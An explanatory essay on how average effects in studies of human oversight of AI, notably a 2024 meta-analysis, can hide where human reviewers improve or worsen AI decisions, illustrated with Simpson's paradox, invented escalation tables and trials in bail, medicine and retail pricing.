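# How averages hide where human oversight of AI helps and where it harms

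## Where does the claim that human oversight adds nothing come from?

Human oversight of AI means that a person can review, correct, stop or replace what an AI system decides or does. A criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin, uses a simple form of it. At an arrested person's first hearing, an algorithm named the Public Safety Assessment calculates risk scores from the person's age and criminal record, and a fixed formula converts the scores into a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail. The judge reads the recommendation and then decides. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the judge was more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage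 points.

Lawmakers rely on people to oversee AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight. Critics respond that nobody has shown that the overseer helps much. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI systems seem safe without justification. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The belief that a human overseer adds nothing comes largely from that meta-analysis. Its numbers are sound, as far as anyone has shown, but the best-known one doesn't measure whether an overseer adds anything.

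An override is a human decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. The effect of oversight is the outcome with the AI and human together minus the outcome with the AI alone, on the same kind of cases. The average effect is the average of this difference over all cases. A segment is a group of cases, people or tasks defined by features known before the oversight takes place, such as first arrests or X-rays of children. A segment effect is the average of this difference within one segment.

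### The outcome that never happened

Every case has two potential outcomes: what happens if the AI acts alone, and what happens if a person reviews the AI's decision. For case *i*, the effect of oversight is

*Y<sub>i</sub>*(AI and human) − *Y<sub>i</sub>*(AI alone).

Each case is decided either with a human reviewer or without one, so nobody can observe the reviewer's effect in a single case. If a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have held for bail, researchers cannot see what would have happened under the algorithm's decision. They can estimate an average effect, provided that the cases with a human reviewer resemble the cases without one.

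The surest way to get such groups is to choose at random which cases a person reviews. Without this randomisation, comparisons can easily go wrong. Suppose a hospital sends its hardest scans to a human reviewer and lets the AI handle the rest. The reviewed scans will probably contain more errors, and a careless analyst will blame the reviewer. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that the compared groups differ in something other than the oversight that also affects the outcome.

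Courts pose a further difficulty that a lottery does not fully remove. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on judging algorithms against human decision-makers, describes it using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant skips the hearing only if the judge released that defendant. When a judge overrides the algorithm by detaining someone it would have released, no record shows which of them was right, even though such overrides are the decisions one would most like to grade.

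Ben-Michael and colleagues got around part of this by randomising whether the judge saw the recommendation. They could not compute the judge's error rate in either group, because they did not know how many of the people assigned cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. But randomisation made the share of would-be offenders the same, on average, in both groups, so they could estimate the difference between the two error rates without knowing that share. The trial never tested the algorithm acting alone, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference between its error rate and the judge's, but these were close enough together to be useful. In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, chiefly by requiring cash bail from people who would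 not have reoffended.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

In most laboratory experiments the researchers know the right answer to every case, so selective labels do not arise. Confusion comes in through the choice of baseline. Write H for the performance of people alone, AI for the system alone, and HAI for the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the meta-analysis at issue, distinguish these comparisons:

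- HAI against H, or "human augmentation": does the AI help the person?
- HAI against AI, or "AI augmentation": does the person help the AI?
- HAI against whichever of H and AI is better, or "human-AI synergy": does the combination beat its best part?

The effect of oversight is the difference between HAI and AI. The other two baselines can give a very different impression of the same data. For example, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors written descriptions of difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of answers. Doctors who made a first attempt and then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57.5%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

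A hospital wondering whether to give its doctors the model would see a gain of 20 percentage points. A company already running the model, and wondering whether to put a doctor in charge of the final answer, would see a loss of about 20. Most of that loss came from doctors who did not take good advice. In 178 answers the doctor began wrong while GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected 85 of them. Harm in the other direction was rare: of 69 answers that began right, one turned wrong after a mistaken suggestion. (These were tidy case descriptions with a single correct diagnosis each, which flatters any system that works from text.)

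Comparing the combination with the better of the human and the AI suits someone who can choose any arrangement, including the human alone or the AI alone. This is a stricter test than either of the other comparisons, and a combination can fail it while still doing much better than the AI alone. Suppose the AI gets 60% of cases right, people get 80%, and the two together get 75%. Synergy is then minus 5 points because the combination does worse than people alone, but the effect of oversight on the AI's accuracy is plus 15 points.

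### What the meta-analysis found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and humans and AI together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

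The experiments measured different things: accuracy, error, quality, time. To put them on one scale, the team used Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean of HAI − mean of the baseline) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores between participants, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. If participants' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

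On average, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone (−0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than humans alone (+0.64). The paper highlights these two figures, and other writers repeat them. The comparison with the AI alone is in the supplement. Combinations performed somewhat better than the AI on average (+0.30, interval −0.03 to 0.62), though the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). The interval includes no effect and a fairly large gain, but almost no average loss.

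The next table gives the pooled values of *g* from Vaccaro and colleagues, overall and for the groups of experiments that matter most here.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against human alone | Against AI alone (effect of oversight) | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
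| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

Most of the gap between −0.23 and +0.30 comes from the experiments in which the human was better alone. There, the synergy figure compares the combination with people alone, not with the AI alone. Where the AI was better alone, the synergy figure and the effect of oversight are the same comparison, and they agree apart from a rounding-sized difference in the fitted models. The −0.23 therefore averages two different effects, that of adding a person to a stronger AI and that of adding an AI to a stronger person.

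Part of the larger figure, +2.20, shows only that the AI was weak, because when people are better than the AI at a task, a person who ignored it completely would also beat it. The average of +0.30 depends heavily on the share of cases in each segment. The AI was the stronger party in about two thirds of the effect sizes, and weighting −0.53 and +2.20 by their counts gives roughly +0.36, close to the model's estimate. If the AI had been stronger in more than about 81% of comparisons, the same two figures would have given a negative average. Researchers' choice of tasks and systems determined these shares, and there is no reason to expect the same shares in a hospital or a bank.

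The choice of baseline also biases the synergy figure slightly against the combination. The human and AI scores are both noisy estimates, so the higher of the two, which serves as the baseline, tends to be an overestimate. The effect is probably small where one scored far higher than the other.

Decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options or give a number, made up most of the data. The common summary is that combining humans and AI causes losses on these tasks, and the combination did perform worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the AI alone, the estimated effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.57. Results looked better for creation tasks, such as writing text, against every baseline except humans alone, but these tasks supplied only 34 effect sizes.

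Retellings have tended to blur these distinctions. *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the researchers work, said that the combination did not perform better than AI on its own. That is defensible as a statement about statistical significance, but a reader will take it to mean that the person contributed nothing, which +0.30 does not support. In the same article, Malone said that giving up on combining humans with AI would be the wrong lesson. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) states the claim more narrowly, limiting the negative human contribution to decision tasks that have checkable answers and on which the AI is already stronger. This fits the −0.53 reasonably well.

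Wilson and colleagues also infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, since human-AI combinations do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger party. The data do not show this, because a better AI raises the baseline against which that loss is measured. Compared with people working alone, combinations gained more when the AI was stronger (+0.74) than when it was weaker (+0.40). If a hospital moves to a better model, its doctors may well improve even as the gap between them and the model widens.

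### How much the experiments disagree

Even the right average would be a poor guide to any one setting, because the experiments' results varied so much. Meta-analysts often report *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error cannot explain. At 0%, all the experiments could be measuring the same true effect, with their results differing only by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found an *I*² of 97.7% for synergy and 99.3% for the comparison with the AI alone.

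*I*² is a proportion, so it can be high even when true effects differ little, if the studies are precise enough. Tau-squared, the variance of the true effects, measures the spread itself. For synergy it was 1.19, which makes the standard deviation about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% lie above zero. The raw counts are similar. Of 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive when the comparison was with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Against the AI alone, 165 were positive and 150 negative. The average effect of oversight in these tasks is near zero because gains and losses largely cancel.

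Some of the variation was related to the year of publication. Synergy was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, qualifies the headline result by noting that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. We can't tell from the data whether people and designs got better or researchers merely picked different tasks.

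Explanations of the AI's answer and displays of its confidence, which designers had hoped would help, made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that these typically had a single session, with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Ten studies included feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in conditions with explanations, where synergy averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the studies randomised feedback, so something else about those experiments could be responsible. Still, the average comes largely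 from overseers who never found out which of their overrides were mistakes, and they are a poor stand-in for overseers with years on the job.

### Fake reviews and woodpeckers

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their result with two tasks from a single project, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and identified birds in photographs. The tasks shared an interface and a pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

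| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Against human | Against AI | Against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people at both tasks, but people helped the AI at only one, where they helped a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

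The original experiments complicate that reading. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with AI, or with AI plus warnings about its weak spots. The AI was a mock-up that gave prepared answers to 30 items. It was right on 19 of 20 items in the main group, two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was therefore 22 of 30, or 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90%. When the items were reviews, the difficult groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. When the items were birds, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

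The 69% and the 90% appear to come from the participants who received the warnings. Those who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not score significantly higher than people without AI on either task. On the woodpeckers they did worse, because they trusted an AI that was wrong four times out of five. The two examples therefore illustrate oversight by people who have been told where the AI fails, and most overseers are told much less.

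The bird result also shows how much an average can hide. Participants got 90% right, or about 27 of 30 birds, while the AI got 22. The AI made only one mistake in the main group, so people could have done better there by at most one bird. They must therefore have got at least seven of the ten difficult birds right, while the AI got three. Oversight thus improved accuracy by at least 40 percentage points on the difficult birds and by at most 5 on the rest, and the average of 17 is far from both. That average would be smaller if the set included fewer wrens and woodpeckers.

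Lack of skill at spotting fakes cannot fully explain the hotel review results. There were only two possible answers, and the warnings gave the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten flagged reviews and accepted it on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any of the reviews. Participants scored 69%. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings left people unsure what to do, whereas a warning that the AI confuses two particular woodpeckers points people to the alternative answer.

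*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another way people can worsen the results of a strong AI. In its model, people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they know, even when both rest on the same evidence, so they combine the two badly. If the overlap is small, even imperfect reasoners benefit from the advice. As the AI improves, the harm from combining the two badly eventually outweighs the benefit of whatever the person knows that the AI does not.

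### Does the result hold for newer AI?

All of these experiments predate current models. Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis picked a label or predicted a number, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes came from mock-ups like the bird identifier.

In October, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The results were similar to the earlier ones. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (+0.53, *I*² = 92.9%) but worse than the better of human and AI (−0.35, *I*² = 93.8%). The change from −0.23 to −0.35 should not count as a decline, because the intervals overlap and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 when the team leaves out eight outlying experiments. Combinations did better when humans and AI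 handled separate parts of a task, though these comparisons between studies do not establish why.

The −0.35 has the same shifting baseline as the figure before it. How closely it matches the effect of oversight depends on how often the AI was stronger than the human. In this collection, the AI was clearly stronger on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. The −0.35 also rests on 171 effect sizes. More than nine in ten of the results come from experiments that never measured the AI alone, so they cannot show what the person added to it.

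Medicine has even less evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. In the two that could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

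## How can an overall figure contradict the figures it is made of?

Most organisations that have people check an AI system's work have no trial to learn from. They have records: a pile of cases that someone reviewed, a pile that nobody reviewed, and an accuracy figure for each. The obvious move is to subtract one figure from the other. To see how that can go wrong, it helps to write out what an overall figure is:

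overall rate = (share of segment 1 × rate in segment 1) + (share of segment 2 × rate in segment 2) + …

The shares of the different kinds of case add up to 1, and together they are the mix. The overall rate depends on both the mix and the rate for each kind of case. Two sets of cases with different mixes can therefore have different overall rates even if each kind of case has the same rate in both.

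People use "Simpson's paradox" loosely for several problems with averages. In a Simpson reversal, one option does better in every segment but worse in the total. In cancellation, an option helps in some segments and harms in others, and the gains and losses sum to roughly zero. In dilution, a large effect occurs in a segment so rare that it barely changes the average. The average shows the wrong direction of effect only in a reversal. In cancellation and dilution, the average is correct but a poor guide to any particular case.

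### Kidney stones

The standard real example comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, done through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83%. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) breaks down the same results by stone size.

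| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than puncture on both small and large stones, yet worse overall. This happened because large stones are harder to clear, and they made up three quarters of the open operations but less than a quarter of the punctures.

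A reversal needs a big difference in difficulty between segments. Surgeons cleared 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones, a gap of 16 points, while the two treatments differed overall by only 5 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) states that no reversal can happen if one option does better in its worst segment than the other does in its best.

Karl Pearson described a related effect in 1899 and Udny Yule another in 1903. Edward Simpson's 1951 paper gave the phenomenon its name but didn't contain a reversal. In his invented example, treated and untreated patients did equally well overall (50%), although treatment helped both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). Cohen and Nagel had already published a true reversal in 1934, and Colin Blyth first called the phenomenon a paradox in 1972. Reversals should be rare in data with no particular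 structure; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the chance at 3% or less. That low rate shouldn't reassure anyone studying oversight, because organisations deliberately create the imbalance that a reversal requires.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Under escalation, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high, and a person gets the rest. The numbers below are invented.

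| Cases | With review | Without review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97 of 100 (97%) | 855 of 900 (95%) | +2 points |
| Hard | 630 of 900 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | +10 points |
| All | 727 of 1,000 (72.7%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | −18.8 points |

Review raises accuracy on both kinds of case, but a manager who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the reviewers were lowering the organisation's accuracy by almost 19 points, and might well get rid of them. The confounding is the same as in the hospital that sends its hardest scans to a human reviewer.

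The 18.8-point gap combines two opposing effects. If the AI alone had decided the cases that went to reviewers, it would have got 63.5% of them right (95% of the easy tenth and 60% of the rest). That is 28 points below the accuracy on the unreviewed cases, purely because the reviewed cases are harder. The reviewers then raise accuracy by 9.2 points.

Less lopsided sorting can also reverse the totals. With the same accuracies, they reverse once slightly more than 60% of the reviewed cases and slightly less than 40% of the unreviewed cases are hard.

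*When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) describes the same pattern in two invented hospitals. One has lower death rates among both sick and healthy patients but a higher death rate overall (50% against 40%), because it admits more sick patients. Charpentier also notes that a hospital can raise its ranking by turning serious cases away. Reviewers whose employer grades them on raw accuracy have the same reason to avoid hard cases.

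The mix of cases can also change without anyone escalating anything, which can distort before-and-after comparisons. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* gives an example from American schools. Between 1992 and 2012, the average maths score of 17-year-olds fell by a point, although the averages for white, black and Hispanic students all rose slightly. Hispanic students, whose average was below that of white students, had grown from 7% to 22% of the total. Similarly, a company that hires reviewers in the same year it opens its system to harder requests could see overall accuracy fall, even if accuracy improves on both easy and hard requests.

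### Repairing the comparison

The usual fix is standardisation, which applies each pile's segment rates to one common mix of cases. The invented example has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard cases in all, so the common mix is half easy and half hard.

With review: 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 70% = 83.5%

Without review: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The loss of 18.8 points becomes a gain of 6. The same calculation for the kidney stones, using the mix of all 700 patients, puts open surgery ahead by 83% to 78%.

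The size of the gain depends on the mix of cases used to calculate it. With the mix in the reviewed pile, reviewers add 9.2 points, the figure a manager would use to decide whether to keep them. If the organisation extended review to all the other cases, reviewers would add 2.8 points there, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to hire more.

The standardisation formula in *Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2025) requires that the treatment not affect which segment a case belongs to. Standardisation also corrects only for recorded differences. If reviewers get the worst of the hard cases, and the records just say "hard", the corrected figure will still be too low. The reviewed and unreviewed piles must also each contain some cases of every kind. If every hard case goes to a person, there are no unreviewed hard cases from which to calculate the missing 60%. An organisation can avoid this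 by leaving a small random sample of hard cases to the AI or, where that is too risky, by recording what the AI would have decided.

Another way to avoid this problem is to compare whole systems on all the cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a system that passed cases to people when the AI's confidence was low. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the combined system 89.3%. When the people also saw evidence from an AI assistant, without its reasoning or verdict, the combined system reached 91.3%. Each figure covers all the cases, easy and hard, so the way they were divided cannot distort the comparison. Comparing people's accuracy on the cases they received with the AI's accuracy on the cases it kept would have been almost meaningless, because people received the cases the AI was less confident about.

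### Averages that are right and still mislead

Cancellation doesn't require any sorting. Suppose review lowers accuracy by 2 points on 80% of cases, perhaps because reviewers talk themselves out of correct answers, and raises it by 8 points on the other 20%:

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = −1.6 + 1.6 = 0

The true average effect here is zero, and a bigger or better study would give the same result. But an organisation that reviewed only the 20% of cases where review helps would gain 1.6 points compared with reviewing everything or nothing.

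An average effect of zero like this one can also change with the mix of cases. It would be +1 point if the segment that benefits grew to 30% of cases, and −1 point if that segment shrank to 10%. Two hospitals with equally good reviewers and the same AI could therefore publish opposite findings, and both would be right about their own patients.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether an average like this counts as a causal effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Eells and Sober, who called it a "sorry excuse for a causal concept", but sides with John Dupré, who accepted average effects as genuine. For oversight, the answer probably depends on which choices are available. A regulator who must require review for all cases or none needs the average, while anyone who can require it for only some cases needs the effect in each segment.

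Suppose that review raises accuracy from 50% to 80% in a segment that makes up 1% of cases, and has no effect elsewhere. The average effect is 0.3 points. If overall accuracy is about 90%, a trial would need around 160,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 30-point effect within the segment would take only around 40 of its cases per group, and about 4,000 randomly drawn cases per group would include that many. An ordinary trial could therefore easily find "no effect" overall while its data contained good evidence of a large effect in the segment, provided someone had recorded which cases belonged to it. Failing to record this matters a lot if the segment consists of the cases in which a mistake kills someone.

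### What randomising fixes

If a lottery decides which cases get reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed groups have the same mix, apart from luck. The shares in the formula are then identical on both sides, and the difference between the two overall rates becomes

average effect = (share of segment 1 × effect in segment 1) + (share of segment 2 × effect in segment 2) + …

An average of this kind always lies between the smallest and largest segment effects. So if review helps in every segment, it must help overall, and a true reversal is impossible. The same formula gives the averages of 0 and 0.3 in the two examples above, so the lottery does not prevent cancellation or dilution.

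In a small trial, chance can still produce an apparent reversal by putting most of the hard cases in one group. Researchers can largely prevent this by randomly assigning the easy cases and the hard cases separately.

Even when cases are randomly assigned to review, combined counts can mislead unless the chance of review is the same in every segment. Suppose one clinic sees only hard cases and randomly sends 90% of them to review, while another sees only easy cases and randomly sends 10%. Each clinic has run a valid trial, but adding their counts together reproduces the escalation table, with 72.7% against 91.5%. This is one reason meta-analysts calculate an effect within each study and then average the effects, as Vaccaro and colleagues did, instead of combining all the participants in one table.

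Odds ratios are a partial exception. Many studies report them because logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. The odds of a correct answer are the number right divided by the number wrong, so 97% accuracy means odds of 97 to 3. The odds ratio is the odds with review divided by the odds without it. In the invented example, it is 1.70 for easy cases and 1.56 for hard ones. After standardising to the half-and-half mix, the overall odds ratio is 1.47, which is lower than both even though no confounding is left.

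*Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives a cleaner example, with an odds ratio of exactly 5 in each of two equally large groups and 4.1 in the two combined. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, show that there are always weights that combine segment differences, or segment ratios of rates, into the overall figure, but that no such general weights exist for odds ratios. The distortion pulls the overall ratio towards 1, which means no effect, but cannot push it past 1, because overall accuracy still rises if accuracy rises in every segment. Kenah adds that the distortion stays small unless the segments differ greatly in risk and the ratio is far from 1. So an odds ratio from a randomised trial can understate the effect of review in every segment, but this alone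 won't make a benefit look like a harm.

The choice of scale also affects which segment seems to benefit more. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use a trial of blood pressure drugs that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in patients at moderate risk and in those at mild risk. The same 40% was 8 percentage points in the moderate group and 0.6 in the mild group. In the escalation example, review cuts the error rate from 5% to 3% on easy cases, a 40% reduction, and from 40% to 30% on hard cases, a 25% reduction. Review therefore helps more on easy cases when measured by ratio, but five times as much on hard cases when measured by the difference in percentage points. Someone deciding where an hour of review will prevent the most errors should use the difference.

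### Which table should one believe?

So far the split figures have been right and the pooled figure wrong. But Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that splitting the data as finely as possible is not a reliable rule, and that nobody can tell from the numbers alone which table to believe.

In his example, 50% of the patients who took a drug recovered, against 40% of those who didn't. Among men, the figures were 60% with the drug and 70% without. Among women, they were 20% and 30%. The drug cannot change anyone's sex, and men both recovered more often and took the drug more often, so the separate figures for men and women are the right ones to use, and the drug does harm. The same numbers could instead describe patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same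 pressure removes part of the benefit. In that case the overall figures are the right ones, and the drug helps. The correct conclusion therefore depends on whether the drug affects the trait used to group the patients, which the numbers alone don't show.

Simpson had noticed something similar in 1951. He gave one example in which the separate tables made sense and another, about playing cards, in which only the combined table did. Pearl distinguishes such cases with his back-door criterion. It justifies splitting by a single feature if that feature is not a consequence of the treatment and blocks every path by which something other than the treatment could link treatment and outcome. Case difficulty meets both conditions in the escalation example, because it exists before anyone reviews the case and is the only reason the two piles differ.

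Finer splits of the data are not always better. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that the conclusion can reverse each time one adds another factor, for any number of factors. They construct a case in which an 80% success rate beats a 60% one and the ranking then reverses three times in a row. Real data will rarely do this, but the proof shows that splitting the data further is not guaranteed to lead to the right conclusion.

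Using only features that existed before the review is a good rule, though even that can fail without a lottery. Suppose some shift managers are cautious. They send more cases to review, whatever the difficulty, and they also put more warning flags on files. Hard cases attract flags too, but the flags have no influence on who gets reviewed. Under a relaxed manager, most flagged files are hard and few get reviewed. Under a cautious one, many flagged files are ordinary and most get reviewed. An analyst who looks only at flagged files will therefore compare ordinary reviewed cases with hard unreviewed ones, and will think too well of the reviewers. The pooled comparison was fair to begin with. (If a lottery assigns the reviews, any feature fixed before the lottery is safe to split by.)

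Pearl thinks that reversals surprise people because they read plain statistics as claims about cause and effect. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, reply that a reversal is just as surprising with marbles, where no cause and effect is involved. If the big marbles in each of two bags are more often red than the small ones, people expect the same after someone tips both bags into a box. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues surveyed students on the arithmetic, only 12% answered correctly. This seems a fair objection to Pearl's explanation of the surprise, but it doesn't affect the advice about tables, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues say they offer no general rule for what to do when a reversal turns up.

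### Splitting by override

Records of human oversight usually show whether the reviewer overrode the AI, but this feature fails the criterion because an override happens after the review has begun and because of it. Unreviewed cases have no overrides, so there are no matching unreviewed cases to compare the overridden ones with. Comparing two ways of reviewing can also go wrong.

In another invented example, an AI gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Its reviewers are overconfident and override it 300 times, mostly wrongly. The organisation randomly picks half of its reviewers and tells them to override only when they are sure. They then handle 1,000 similar cases.

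| Cases | No instruction | Told to override less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 120 of 300 right (40.0%) | 38 of 100 right (38.0%) | −2.0 points |
| Accepted | 620 of 700 right (88.6%) | 738 of 900 right (82.0%) | −6.6 points |
| All | 740 of 1,000 right (74.0%) | 776 of 1,000 right (77.6%) | +3.6 points |

The instruction improves overall accuracy, even though it seems to do harm in both rows. Accuracy among accepted cases fell because that group now includes AI mistakes that reviewers used to catch. Overall accuracy rose because reviewers stopped changing 118 correct answers to wrong ones, which outweighed the 82 wrong answers they no longer corrected. The escalation table shows the same kind of reversal, but for the instruction the pooled figure is the right one to use, because the instruction greatly changed the relative sizes of the groups. Pearl's theorem that an action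 which helps in every group must help overall holds only if the action doesn't change those relative sizes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real example of this. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but the average fell in every grade group from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best B students became A students, which lowered the average of both groups.

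Overrides are still worth counting. When researchers know the right answers and have recorded the AI's answers, as in the kidney diagnosis trial with GPT-5, they can see exactly how the reviewers changed the result by counting the wrong answers they corrected and the right answers they spoiled. But it is a mistake to treat "overridden" and "accepted" as kinds of case with effects of their own.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) splits results from 122 items on which an AI's confidence was low in two ways. The first is by whether people took up the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who took it up got 22.0% of answers right, and people who rejected it got 28.9%. Those who rejected it may have known more or had easier items, so the 6.9-point difference shouldn't be read as the harm done by following bad advice. The second split is by whether the AI was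 right. Compared with people who had no help, those with help scored 17.4 points higher where the AI was right and 5.3 points higher where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. This split is sound because the AI's answer is right or wrong before anyone sees it. However, it can't help decide which cases to send to a person, because nobody knows at that point which answers are wrong.

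## In which cases does human judgement improve on the AI, and in which does it make things worse?

An organisation can send people only the cases where they help if it can recognise those cases in advance. Randomised experiments in retail, radiology and child protection have looked for features that identify them. Only the retail experiments measured the effect of oversight directly, by comparing the human and AI together with the AI alone. The radiology and child protection experiments mainly measured how much an AI helps people (HAI against H), and working out from this whether people help the AI takes further steps.

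### Price cuts in an online shop

At Zalando, a European fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, from 0% to 70%. The managers of a product category can override it, but only to cut the price further. They follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. However, they choose a single discount for all countries.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando let managers propose overrides as usual, then blocked them for a random selection of products. Unlike ordinary records of overrides, the experiments therefore provide a fair comparison group for the overridden products, made up of products whose proposed overrides were blocked.

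To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included in the first experiment only the half of the overrides that looked worst in advance, based on the company's forecasts of the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. These overrides covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. Blocking them for 15 days raised prices by about a third, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%.

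That last figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because profit on these products was so small to begin with that even a small change is large as a percentage. When the researchers divided the products in two by predicted quality, one group was making a loss. Fifteen days is also a short time to judge a discount, since discounts are partly meant to clear stock. If Zalando later had to sell the leftover clothes cheaply, part of the gain would disappear.

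The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override, good or bad, in the treatment group for 13 days. Across all products, profit fell by 3.6%, which could be due to chance. The next table shows what happened to the products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −38.1% | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
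| Better-looking half | −51.2% | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |
| Worse-looking half | −20.9% | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |

Profit fell by about a third without the better-looking overrides, so they were clearly worth having. A manager who saw only the top row could not have known this. It is uncertain whether the worse-looking half did any harm this time.

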